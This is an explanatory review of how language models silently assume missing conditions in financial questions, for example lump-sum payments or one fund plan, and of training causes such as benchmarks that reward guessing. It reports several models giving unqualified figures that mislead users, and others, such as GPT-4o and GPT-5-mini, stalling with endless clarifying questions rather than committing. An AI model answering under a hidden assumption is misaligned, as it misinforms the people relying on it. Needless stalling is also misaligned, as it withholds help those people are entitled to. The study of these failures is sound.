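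When the question stated the condition, most models were right 75% to 99% of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were always right. Most models could therefore do the arithmetic. When the question left the condition open, 149 of 713 answers gave a figure without naming the condition or asking about it. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7, Qwen3.5-122B, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Maverick gave 140 of those answers. If the 713 answers were spread evenly across the eleven models, these five did this in roughly four answers out of ten.

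In the 713 answers counted, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol had no silent defaults, meaning answers that commit to one interpretation of the question without saying so. However, the same two models also recorded what each answer had stated, and the count includes only answers on which their records agreed. If every answer they disagreed on contained a silent default, the rate on questions answered with tools could be as high as 10% for Claude and 30% for GPT-6.1 Sol. That seems unlikely, because a model from outside the panel re-read 160 of the two models' answers and found no silent defaults.

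More than half of the silent answers (81) concerned how the investor had paid in. All 81 assumed a single lump sum, even though someone who says "I have been investing" since 2021 has probably made more than one payment. For the Direct plan of HDFC Flexi Cap, a lump sum left for five years earned 15.67% a year, while monthly payments over the same period earned 13.66%. Assuming a lump sum would therefore overstate a monthly investor's return by about two percentage points a year. The difference was immaterial for one fund, so the assumption mattered in 72 of the 81 answers.

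Unlike straight-line depreciation, the lump sum is a poor guess at what the user means. Models may choose it because it is the easiest return to calculate. It needs only a starting price and a final price, whereas monthly payments need a price for every payment date.

When the models fetched their own data, they were more likely to answer from one plan without saying so if they had looked up only that plan. This happened in 44 of 65 cases, compared with 4 of 80 where the model had fetched both plans. Most of the gap comes from three models that never fetched both. The four models that fetched both only some of the time show the same tendency, with 6 of 23 cases after fetching one plan and 1 of 43 after fetching both, but those numbers are small.

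Even careful answers, which showed both plans, depended on the order of the table's columns. In 130 of these 145 answers, the plan in the first column came first. Swapping the columns changed which plan the answer gave first in 61 of 84 pairs of otherwise identical questions. This is a milder fault than a silent default because the answers labelled both figures, and nobody tested whether readers act on the first figure they see. Grok 4.7 also called the Regular plan "the standard plan" in 8 of the 10 answers that listed it first, and in none that listed it second. An adviser who earns commission on Regular plans would have a reason to put that column first.

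### Giving the model someone to ask

In these experiments, a model could ask a question but received no answer. In *FinInteract*, Wang, Kwok and colleagues (2026) added a simulated user who answers the model's questions. They built 173 questions from company filings, 120 in Chinese and 53 in English, adapting the design of *InteractComp*, a set of 210 ambiguous search questions from nine subject areas.

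Each question has at least two correct answers, depending on how it is read. Workday's operating income, for example, grew by 126.8% under US accounting rules and by 26% on the company's adjusted measure. A hidden note specifies which reading the user intends. The model has up to ten rounds to search the filings, ask yes-or-no questions and give its final answer. GPT-5 simulates the user and answers "yes", "no" or "I don't know" based on the hidden note. The final answer is marked correct only if it matches the intended reading.

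Five of the models below answered all 173 questions. Wang and colleagues tested the newer models on only 50, and also had two people with financial knowledge answer 50.

| | Number of questions | Search only (% correct) | Search and questions to the user (% correct) | Told the intended reading (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 173 | 6.4 | 20.2 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4o | 173 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 93.1 |
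| GPT-5-mini | 173 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 173 | 28.3 | 11.6 | 90.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 173 | 35.8 | 28.9 | 91.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50 | 46 | 44 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | 50 | 40 | 40 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 50 | 38 | 34 | – |
| Grok 4.5 | 50 | 40 | 32 | – |
| GPT-5.6 | 50 | 36 | 30 | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50 | 6 | 30 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 50 | 28 | 24 | – |
| People | 50 | – | 30 | – |

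Wang and colleagues conclude that interaction limits the models more than financial knowledge does. Models were right at least 90% of the time when they had the intended reading and the relevant passage, but never reached 45% when they had to find out the reading for themselves. Being able to ask helped GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and three small Qwen models not in this table, but most models did no better or got worse. For most of the newer models, the change was one to four answers out of 50, so it is safer to say that asking didn't help them than that it hurt.

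Some of the low scores come from models failing to commit to an answer rather than guessing. GPT-4o asked the user something in 99% of cases, and 87% of its wrong answers were refusals to commit, such as a request for the exact period after the user had already replied. GPT-5-mini gave a definite figure once in 173 attempts. It usually ended with an open-ended question or kept asking until it ran out of rounds. Both models commit too rarely, so a bank would be wrong to read the 0% as a rate of guessing.

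GPT-4o's results without clarifying questions come closer to measuring guessing. With search alone, it gave the intended answer 12.1% of the time and the answer for the other recorded reading, which Wang and colleagues call the default, 37.0% of the time. If only the default had counted as correct, its accuracy would have been about three times as high. GPT-4o therefore answered according to one of the two readings in roughly half the cases, but the scoring doesn't record whether it stated which reading it had used.

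The choice of intended reading is sometimes odd. For Meta's operating income, the intended answer is $46.75 billion for the whole company, which is surely what most people asking would want, and the default is $62.87 billion for Family of Apps, one of its divisions. For General Electric's revenues, one of the two readings counts only revenue recognised at a single point in time, which few people would have in mind. A GPT-5 model wrote the questions and assigned the readings, so accuracy here measures how often a model recovers the assigned reading, not how often it would satisfy a real user.

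The questions also leave out details that the scoring doesn't count as missing. The rules for writing them forbid dates, so "What was Meta Platforms' operating income?" omits the year as well as the part of the company. Yet only 7 of the 173 questions count as mainly ambiguous about time. The paper criticises models for asking mainly about the period when they should focus on the entity or the measure. Calling that imprecise seems harsh when the year is missing, although the retrieved passage may sometimes show which year is meant.

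The human result suggests that the test is difficult. The two people scored 30%, although they saw a passage with both figures and could ask one yes-or-no question. Choosing between the figures at random would have scored about 50%. In a separate exercise, five annotators wrote down the answer they would treat as correct, and they reported noticing a second defensible answer less than 8% of the time. If people in finance don't see the ambiguity, it is hard to blame a model for missing it, and a reviewer could easily overlook an answer that assumes a condition without saying so.

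The evidence supports half of the conclusion about the bottleneck. Models can pick out the right figure once they know which reading to use, but knowing what to ask can require financial knowledge. Many of the Chinese questions depend on whether "net profit" means the profit attributable to shareholders or the profit after removing one-off items, and a model has to know that both exist before it can ask which one the user wants. A finance-specialised model might be better at knowing what to ask, but Wang and colleagues didn't test one.

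Making GPT-5 ask more questions did not by itself improve its accuracy, which fell from 20.2% to 1.5% when it had to ask four before answering. In a trial on 50 test questions, accuracy rose from 34% to 46% when the prompt required GPT-5 to list the missing conditions, ask about them one at a time and settle them all before answering. The gain amounts to six more correct answers, and the trial can't show which part of the prompt helped.

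In the same trial, GPT-5 scored 34% under the ordinary prompt, with the same software and a set of the same size as the newer models had. Of the newer models, only Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.2 scored higher. With 50 questions, the margin of error on Claude's 44% is about 14 points, so even its lead may be luck. All 173 questions are ambiguous, so a model that asks about everything loses no points for needless questions.

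### How far current models still guess

The experiments with Indian funds give the most recent evidence. The table counts silent answers among the 713 in the second experiment.

| Model | Wrong when given one ambiguous figure | Silent when the plan or payment pattern was open |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | None |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 38 of 126 | None |
| GPT-6 Astra, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Not tested | 9 answers between the four |
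| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99 of 126 | One of the five models with 140 between them |
| Grok 4.7, Qwen3.5-122B, gpt-oss-120b, Llama 4 Maverick | Not tested | The other four of those five |

Claude Opus 5.5 has the best results, but only on the easier of the two tasks, in which both plans are labelled and the model just has to report that there are two. No published results show how it handles a field called "growth". GPT-6.1 Sol has been tested on both tasks and did well, with some errors.

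GPT-6 Astra, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 rarely used a silent default when they had the alternatives. GLM-5.3 gave at least five of the group's nine silent answers, all in cases where it had looked up only one plan.

Gemini 3.8 Flash is harder to classify. It was silent on 8 of the 13 questions that left the payment pattern open and supplied a table. A few of its silent answers about plans were side-by-side layouts that a more lenient marker would pass. In a third experiment, on tax, however, it looked up the investor's circumstances without prompting in every run, as GPT-6.1 Sol did. A model can be careful about one kind of condition but not another, so a good result on tax residence is weak evidence of how it will treat a fund's plans.

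Age explains some of the pattern. Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b date from 2025, and both also made many mistakes when the question was complete. But Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 are among the newest models in the group. Dai and colleagues described general-purpose models as prone to over-commit and guess. That still fits some of them, but it no longer fits the best ones when they can see the alternatives.

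Developers' own safety reports can mislead readers about silent defaults. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, published with the model in June 2026, says that it hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. Hallucination usually means stating something made up. A reply of "14.72%" to an investor in the Regular plan contains a real figure, so a model could hallucinate less and still use silent defaults as often as before.

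All of this concerns Indian funds and company filings. Yadav and colleagues say their experiments don't estimate how often silent defaults occur in real use. They also didn't test a finance-specialised model, so someone choosing between XuanYuan 4.0 and Claude Opus 5.5 would have to test both on questions like these.

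## What in training rewards a guess

Given the same ambiguous records, GPT-6.1 Sol usually flagged the gap or asked about it, while Gemini 3.8 Flash rarely did. Guessing is therefore not inevitable in language models, and the difference between these two probably comes from how their developers trained them. In RealFin, Dai and colleagues attribute guessing to training that rewards a model for producing a response. They may well be right, but they trained no models, so RealFin can't show what caused the behaviour.

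Better evidence would come from comparing one model before and after a single change in its training. Researchers have done this for some stages of training, but for others they rely on a mathematical argument.

### Pretraining and facts without a pattern

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining leads to false statements even when every training document is true. It relates writing a valid reply to the easier task of recognising one.

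1. Divide all plausible replies into valid ones, V, and errors, E.
2. Turn the language model into a classifier that accepts a reply if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors.
3. Test the classifier on a mixture that is half valid text and half errors picked at random.
4. If the classifier accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E| and will sometimes write it.
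5. If the classifier rejects valid replies that are common in real text, a well-calibrated model still gives about that much probability to replies below the threshold. Few of those can be valid, so most of the probability goes to errors.

Together these steps give

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the gap between how often replies above the threshold occur in the model's output and in real text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large gap could improve its training score just by rescaling its probabilities.

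Suppose a model has never seen a person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects all of them, including the right one. That makes it wrong on half of the mixture, so the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. More generally, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate on arbitrary facts like birthdays should be at least about the share of those facts that appear only once in the training text.

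This argument is about missing knowledge, which is rarely the problem when a model assumes straight-line depreciation. The method follows a simple rule that appears in many textbooks, and pretraining teaches such rules well. Kalai and colleagues also say that ambiguous questions fall outside their definition of an error. If a user asks about phones and means landlines, a reply about mobile phones doesn't count as an error, because the user's meaning isn't clear from the question and the reply. By the same reasoning, a reply of just "18,000" doesn't count as an error when the question leaves out the depreciation method.

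Pretraining could still encourage silent defaults through imitation. If worked examples in the training text often use straight-line depreciation without naming it, a model that matches the text closely will do the same. In Kalai and Vempala's earlier theory, as *Innovation* (2026) explains, a fact is any statement in the source documents, true or not. By that definition, an answer of 18,000 with no method named would be a fact, and better pretraining would make the model more likely to produce it. This seems plausible, but none of these researchers counted how often financial texts leave the method out.

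The theorem also applies only to models that match the frequencies in their training text, and later training can change that. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper for general readers, says hallucination is avoidable because a model can abstain when uncertain. Kalai and colleagues therefore need a second argument to explain why later training doesn't make models abstain more.

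### Benchmarks that give abstention no credit

The second argument is that most benchmarks give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know" and a request for clarification. Any answer that might be right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining, as in the earlier calculation with no penalty for errors.

This argument depends only on which answers the marker will accept, so it applies to underdetermined questions, which the pretraining theorem does not cover. If the marker might accept 18,000, giving that figure scores better on average than asking which method the company uses.

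Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies from 1 to 10, and under its instructions an honest "I don't know" might score lower than a fair reply with some made-up content.

In the last step, developers use these scores to choose their data, methods and models, so models keep guessing. This step has the least evidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains more and makes far fewer errors, but its accuracy is slightly lower. Ranking models by accuracy can therefore put the worse one first.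 But OpenAI still released GPT-5-mini, so a slightly lower score evidently doesn't always stop a developer from choosing the more cautious model.

The *Nature* version adds an experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. As a simple safeguard, each model answered a question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. Under ordinary marking, the safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy, so it appeared to make the models worse. The researchers then stated the scoring in the prompt, with penalties for a wrong answer equivalent to 0, 1, 3 or 9 points. The safeguard now improved every model's score at every penalty, though with no penalty it picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

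Whether a safeguard looks worthwhile can therefore depend on the marking scheme. The experiment doesn't show that any developer has rejected a safeguard for this reason, and the researchers didn't retrain a model under either scheme.

The scoring does not fully explain the guessing. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. If guessing were only a sensible response to the scoring, stating a different scoring rule should have fixed it. These models must also have overestimated their chances of being right, or kept answering by default.

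Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, a position paper, compares the rewards for attempting and abstaining on four well-known benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Task | Expected score for an attempt | Score for abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Choose one of four answers | 0.25 for a blind guess | 0 |
| HellaSwag | Choose the best ending to a passage | 0.25 for a blind guess | 0 |
| HumanEval | Write code that passes tests | Above 0 | 0 |
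| GSM8K | Give the exact number | Above 0 | 0 |

All four date from 2021 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the tests developers compete on now. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, also matters because developers use it for reinforcement learning, where a zero for abstaining changes the model directly. Ravikumar separates this effect from the use of scores to choose which model to release. The distinction is important because researchers can test the first effect much more easily than the second.

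Ravikumar also rescored published SimpleQA results, subtracting one point for each wrong answer. GPT-4o fell from second of eight models on accuracy to sixth, just below Claude 3 Haiku, which had answered only a quarter of the questions. All eight scores were negative, so a model that never answered would have come first.

One objection is that developers have already used honesty training to make their models abstain more, without waiting for benchmarks to change. Ravikumar accepts that this has helped when a model recognises its own uncertainty, but conjectures that it doesn't help when a model wrongly believes it knows the answer. Ravikumar would withdraw the claim that benchmark reform is necessary if training alone brought errors on a suitable abstention test below 10%. The questions about Indian funds aren't such a test, but Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol had no silent defaults among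 the answers counted there. That makes the objection look stronger than Ravikumar's reply, at least for missing conditions.

### Worked examples and preferences

Between pretraining and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, developers usually train a model on example replies and then on preferences between replies. *AbstentionBench* contains a rare comparison of these stages. The benchmark has more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets, ranging from medical cases to web searches, and they fall into six groups:

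- questions with no known answer
- false premises
- facts that may have changed since training
- subjective questions
- missing context
- unclear intent

The researchers made three of the datasets by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. The main measure is recall, which is how often the model abstained when it should have. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged the replies, and its judgements matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

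The comparison uses Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. They started from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned it on example replies, and then trained it on preferences. Recall tended to rise through both stages in most groups of questions, but for questions with missing context it fell sharply during fine-tuning on example replies.

The machine question belongs in that group, so this result matters most for finance. The researchers suggest that the examples contained too few questions with missing context. A model that sees many thousands of requests, each followed by a full answer, has little chance to learn that some requests are incomplete. However, a pretrained model continues a text and may never reach a definite answer. If the judge counted some of those continuations as abstentions, the fall in abstentions would look larger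 than it was.

Preference training could also reward guessing. Tülu 3 uses direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Suppose one reply to the machine question is "18,000" and the other is "Which depreciation method do you use?" A rater who sees only these two replies may well prefer the first because it looks finished, but would probably prefer the second after seeing the rest of the conversation, in which the company turns out to use double-declining-balance.

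The evidence for this is indirect and mixed. The explanation predicts that preference training makes models generally less likely to abstain, but the preference stage of Tülu 3 didn't have that effect. However, most of the preferences used in that stage came from another language model, not from people. Kalai and colleagues also list human feedback among the methods that reduced hallucination in earlier studies.

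OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning, which relied largely on human feedback. Before this training, the model's confidence in its multiple-choice answers closely matched how often it was right, but afterwards the match was much worse. A model with poorly calibrated confidence has a weaker basis for deciding when to abstain, but these results don't show whether raters preferred guesses. To test that directly, researchers could ask people to choose between an immediate figure and a clarifying question, first showing them only the replies and then the whole conversation.

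### Reinforcement learning on problems that always have answers

*AbstentionBench* found that fine-tuning for reasoning reduced abstention by an average of 24% across two pairs of models. It compared DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and s1.1 32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Each reasoning model was fine-tuned from the model it was compared with, so differences in size or pretraining can't explain the loss. Abstention also fell on the mathematics and science questions, where s1.1 had become more accurate on the complete versions.

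Developers trained both reasoning models in these comparisons on worked solutions from stronger models rather than with reinforcement learning, though the comparisons are often taken as evidence about reinforcement learning. Learning to copy those solutions was enough to reduce abstention. Copying and reinforcement learning both use training problems that nearly always have an answer.

Tülu 3's training includes a stage of reinforcement learning on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check. Abstention fell during that stage too. Results for the 70-billion-parameter version were consistent with this.

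In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used reinforcement learning to train four small open models, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A correct answer received a reward of 1. A wrong answer or a refusal received 0, even though every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

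They then tested the models on 600 school-level mathematics problems that people had labelled as unanswerable. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of these before training and 8% afterwards. Refusals also fell for the other three models, and on two other sets of unanswerable questions, one of them about general facts.

A loss after training could have several causes, such as longer replies or a general drift away from following instructions, so Shi and colleagues repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions, on which only "I don't know" earned the point. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then refused 85% of the test problems instead of 8%. The method was otherwise the same, so whether reinforcement learning makes a model guess depends on whether any training problems reward it for declining to answer. Fin-R1 was not rewarded for this either, as its training gave no point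 for naming a missing condition.

The result has limits, partly because only the exact words "I don't know" in the required place counted as a refusal. A reply of "the price is missing" scored the same as a made-up price. In some of the 70% of cases where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct didn't refuse before training, it may have pointed out what was missing. The models are also small and date from 2024, and mathematics problems have fewer conventions to fall back on than financial ones. Teaching a model to point out that no interest rate is given may not be as easy when most textbooks use the same default.

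Some evidence suggests that the effect spreads beyond mathematics. Ravikumar describes a 2026 study by Yin and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on the mathematics problems in GSM8K made models more likely to call tools they didn't have, even though the training involved no tools. The same problem appeared when a prompt alone switched a model into step-by-step reasoning. Rewards therefore can't be the whole explanation, and reasoning at length may contribute.

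*AbstentionBench* reports a similar result. When s1.1 could reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512, its accuracy improved, but it abstained about as well as before on one set of mathematics problems and worse on another. The results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. All of these models are old now. Developers of current models almost certainly use far more reinforcement learning, yet some of those models rarely assume a fund's plan without saying so, so the loss in abstention is not permanent.

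### Why reasoning models still choose "none of the above"

Reasoning models did very well on RealFin's "none of the above" (NOTA) questions, which seems odd if reasoning training reduces abstention. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 are the closest comparison, because DeepSeek built both on the same pretrained model. R1, the reasoning model, chose NOTA more often than V3, by 10 percentage points in English and 37 in Chinese.

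RealFin and *AbstentionBench* can score the same unstated assumption differently. As with the bond question, a model can assume a default without saying so, find that its result isn't listed, and pick "none of the above", which RealFin marks as correct. If the same model were asked the machine question without options, it would reply "18,000", which *AbstentionBench* would mark as a failure to abstain.

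Reasoning training makes a model better at finishing the calculation and checking the result against the options. That should raise its score on NOTA questions whether or not it notices the missing condition. RealFin's published explanations fit this account. It reports reasoning accuracy for three models in its reasoning group, and each named the missing condition in less than a third of its replies.

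Some reasoning models may detect a missing condition without mentioning it in their final answers. In *AbstentionBench*, both models expressed uncertainty more often in their written reasoning than in their final answers. But not all of these expressions show that a model recognised a missing condition. Counting them as abstentions also made the models appear to abstain on more questions that did have answers, especially s1.1, whose developers encouraged it to write "Wait" and question its own work.

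A tester could check this account by giving s1.1 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct the same incomplete multiple-choice questions. The options would leave out the usual default answer but include both "none of the above" and "cannot be determined". If the account is right, s1.1 should choose "none of the above" more often than Qwen and "cannot be determined" less often.

### Which causes have the best evidence

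The table ranks the proposed causes by how well the evidence isolates them, and gives an experiment that could change each one's place.

| Proposed cause | Why it ranks here | Experiment that could move it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rewards on problems that always have an answer | Researchers changed the problems, and refusals changed with them | Train on Fin-R1's financial questions, with and without incomplete ones |
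| 2. Example replies that always give an answer | Abstention fell after this training, but nobody varied the examples alone | Add incomplete questions to the examples and change nothing else |
| 3. Choosing models by their accuracy | Guessing provably scores best, but its effect on developers' choices is unknown | Compare the versions a developer rejected with the one it released |
| 4. Raters who prefer a full answer | The results point in both directions | Train one copy on ratings of first replies and another on ratings of whole conversations |
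| 5. Pretraining | The proof doesn't cover missing conditions | Pretrain one copy on texts that always name the method and another on texts that don't |

The order of the third and fourth causes is debatable. Preference training at least has before-and-after results, but they don't consistently show more guessing. The first half of the argument about accuracy is sound, and this cause could rank higher if a developer published its internal comparisons.

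The evidence that reinforcement learning causes guessing is stronger than the evidence for earlier training stages, but its effect may be smaller. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed to say "I don't know" on 70% of the unanswerable problems before Shi and colleagues' reinforcement learning, and on 92% after it. Unless the scoring missed many refusals that were worded differently, most of that model's guessing came from the earlier stages.

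## How a model fills the gap while answering

Rewards for definite answers may explain why a model gives a figure when the depreciation method is missing, but not why it gives 18,000 instead of 40,000. Dai and colleagues explain such choices in a single sentence, using default logic, a system Raymond Reiter published in 1980 for drawing conclusions from what is normally true. The comparison helps show when an assumption is safe, but it doesn't establish what happens inside a model.

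### Assuming what is normally true

In ordinary logic, a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows when more facts arrive. Default logic drops this requirement. Its rules have three parts:

known fact : assumption / conclusion

Someone who knows the fact and nothing that contradicts the assumption may draw the conclusion. The textbook example is that birds normally fly. A person who knows only that Tweety is a bird may conclude that Tweety flies, but must withdraw that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin.

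For the machine question, the rule would be

the company depreciates a machine : it uses straight-line / it uses straight-line

If the model assumes straight-line depreciation, the cost, useful life and residual value give a charge of 18,000. If the company's accounts specify double-declining-balance, that assumption no longer applies and the model has to discard the figure.

People often reason like this in conversation. If a friend says that her savings account pays 5% and asks what 1,000 will earn, 50 is a sensible reply, based on the assumption that she will leave the money there for a year. That assumption is safe because she probably shares it, and if she plans to close the account after six months, she will notice that 50 is too much and say so.

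A manager who receives only "18,000" has less chance to correct it, because the reply doesn't indicate that the company's accounting policy matters. If the company uses double-declining-balance depreciation and the manager enters 18,000, the company will overstate its pre-tax profit for the year by 22,000.

Defaults can also conflict. Suppose the user mentions that the company used double-declining-balance for its last machine. Companies normally use straight-line, but they normally keep the method they used before. Default logic then gives two separate sets of conclusions, one with a charge of 18,000 and one with 40,000, and no rule for choosing between them. A cautious reasoner accepts only what both sets contain, such as total depreciation of 90,000 over five years, so an unqualified answer of 18,000 goes beyond what it would accept.

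None of this shows that a language model stores rules about normal cases and checks them against the question. Dai and colleagues say that when a model picks an option, it has implicitly completed the question with an assumption that leads to that option. This description fits almost any choice. In the bond question, each of three options follows from some plausible duration, so the description would also fit a model that picked one of the three at random.

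Default logic describes many silent defaults well, but it has not been shown to be the mechanism that produces them. Some real defaults fit it poorly, such as the lump sum that models assumed for people who had "been investing" since 2021. A model may instead continue with the calculation that has the fewest steps, or the one that most often followed similar words in its training text.

### One audit question in two languages

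Dai and colleagues print GPT-5.1-mini's replies to their audit question in both English and Chinese. The question asks which of four measures an accountant should take on discovering a material misstatement caused by fraud:

- A: issue a modified audit report, which departs from the usual clean opinion
- B: assess again how likely it is that fraud has distorted the accounts
- C: check whether the evidence collected earlier can still be trusted
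- D: expand the audit procedures

The reference answer is B and C.

| | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | BC | ABCD |
| Confidence | 85 | 91 |
| Model's reason on A | Premature at this stage | Do this where necessary |
| Model's reason on D | Not automatically required | The auditor should do this |
| Explanation by Dai and colleagues | The model assumed the international standard, ISA 240 | Professional terms triggered recall of every related rule |

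According to Dai and colleagues, the missing condition is the auditing standard. If so, the model over-commits in both answers, and BC is marked correct only because it matches the reference. But neither of the model's explanations mentions a standard, so the claim that it assumed ISA 240 in English is inferred from its answer.

The model gives different answer letters in English and Chinese, but in both languages it treats a modified report as something that may be needed later. In English it leaves this measure out because it isn't always required, while in Chinese it includes it with the words "where necessary". The difference could come from how the model read "should". The Chinese question also asks what the measures "include", which may prompt a longer list. In either case, ambiguous wording would explain the difference, rather than a missing standard.

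Dai and colleagues name the Chinese words for "fraud" and "material misstatement" as the triggers, but the English question contains both terms and the model didn't select every option. The terms alone can't explain the difference unless they have a stronger effect in Chinese. That could be the case if, for example, Chinese exam books usually list all four measures under those headings, but nobody has checked. Dai and colleagues offer the same explanation for DISC-FinLLM and FinGPT, but those two models also failed most of the complete questions.

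Textbooks present a technical term with its rule and a worked example, so it is still reasonable to hypothesise that the term makes a model start following that example before checking what the question supplies. Testing this would require asking the same questions in technical and plain language.

Dai and colleagues illustrate their other explanation, that context-dependent Chinese words hide gaps, with a verb that can mean "walk" or "leave". The verb isn't a financial term, and the audit question reads just as smoothly in English without its standard. RealFin's overall scores don't show whether the explanation is right either. Its English questions come from investment exams and its Chinese ones from accounting exams, so a difference in scores may reflect the subject as much as the language. Both questions in the audit pair cover the same subject, but this is a single pair that Dai and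 colleagues chose as an illustration.

### How often defaults match what people want

Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, write that models silently supply assumed values for omitted facts 41.1% of the time. The source of that figure measured something else, so the figure is not a reliable estimate of how common silent defaults are.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, studied the standing instructions that developers write for their products. They collected 20 requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of the requirements and left out the other ten. They then measured how often Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini satisfied each requirement when the prompt left it out.

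In 41.1% of cases, the model satisfied an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. This figure therefore measures how often models guessed correctly and very reliably, not how often they guessed. The other 58.9% were not all wrong guesses, because a requirement that a model satisfied 97% of the time falls into that group. The requirements were preferences, such as starting with a summary or warning travellers about the weather, rather than missing facts.

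Lou and Shin misdescribe a second result. In the original study, leaving out a requirement lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average and by as much as 93.1%. Lou and Shin report that accuracy fell by up to 20 percentage points compared with a fully specified prompt, but the study's drops of more than 20% occurred when the model or prompt changed.

Models did best on unstated requirements that nearly everyone shares. They reliably satisfied 70.7% of the unstated requirements about format, but only 22.9% of those that apply in particular situations, such as the weather warning. The conditions missing from financial questions are probably more like the situational ones. For example, which plan an investor holds matters only for funds with more than one plan, and a change in tax law matters only for sales after a certain date.

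A model's defaults can also change when its developer updates it. After an update, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. The later of two GPT-4o versions released a few months apart was 48% less likely than the earlier one to produce text that was easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for it. A bank that relies on its assistant to assume straight-line depreciation would need to check after every update that it still does.

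### Whether models notice the gap

A model that silently assumes a default may have failed to detect a missing condition, or may have detected it and answered anyway, and the reply looks the same in both cases. The problem is harder to see in a long conversation because, as Zitnik Lab points out, an early assumption affects every later turn and may surface only in the final answer, if at all.

The best evidence from recent models concerns conflicting information. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave models a claim and some evidence and asked whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a warning about people with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models answered "refutes", with an average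 confidence of 0.96.

On 150 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting, GPT-5.6 Terra picked a side 44 times and Claude Sonnet 5 45 times. Xu then presented the same claims and evidence in a new conversation, asking only whether the evidence pointed both ways and requesting a quotation for each side. GPT-5.6 Terra reported the conflict in 29 of its 44 cases and Claude in 28 of its 45. On claims where the models had been right to pick a side, GPT-5.6 Terra reported a conflict only about 8% of the time and Claude about 12%, so they weren't simply answering yes to the question.

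Asking a model about a conflict can lead it to detect one it had missed, so this result doesn't show that the models had detected the conflict when they gave their verdicts. In a second experiment, which comes closer to showing this, Xu had the models list the evidence for and against a claim before judging it. GPT-5.6 Terra still picked a side on 27 of the conflicting claims, and for 18 of those it had listed evidence against its verdict. Claude picked a side on 33 and had listed evidence against its verdict for 23 of them.

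These results cover two of the four models Xu tested. Xu excluded gpt-oss-120b and Mistral Small 4 because they often failed to recognise a conflict they had reported earlier. Conflicting evidence also differs from a missing condition, because a model can quote both sides of a conflict but can't quote a missing depreciation method.

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five open reasoning models of 7 to 14 billion parameters mathematics problems with deleted facts or other defects. The prompt told the models not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. The models abstained on only 17% to 54% of the unanswerable problems. In some failures the model invented a detail, such as a handling charge of $9.99. In others it repeated its reasoning until it reached the 10,000-token limit.

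The researchers then interrupted the failed attempts partway and asked for an immediate answer. The models abstained correctly in more than half of the cases where their reasoning had been looping, and in some of the cases where they had invented details. When asked at the same points to explain why the problem was unanswerable, they usually gave the right reason, but that request reveals that the problem is flawed.

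They also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones. By the end of the reasoning, most probes were right more than 80% of the time. The information was present inside the models, though a model doesn't necessarily use everything a probe can extract. Some of what the probes detect may also be surface wording. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, probes trained on conversations could detect when a conversation had become answerable, but did no better than a classifier that just counts words. However, probes for missing information that were trained on one set of mathematics problems also worked on another, which suggests they detect something more general there.

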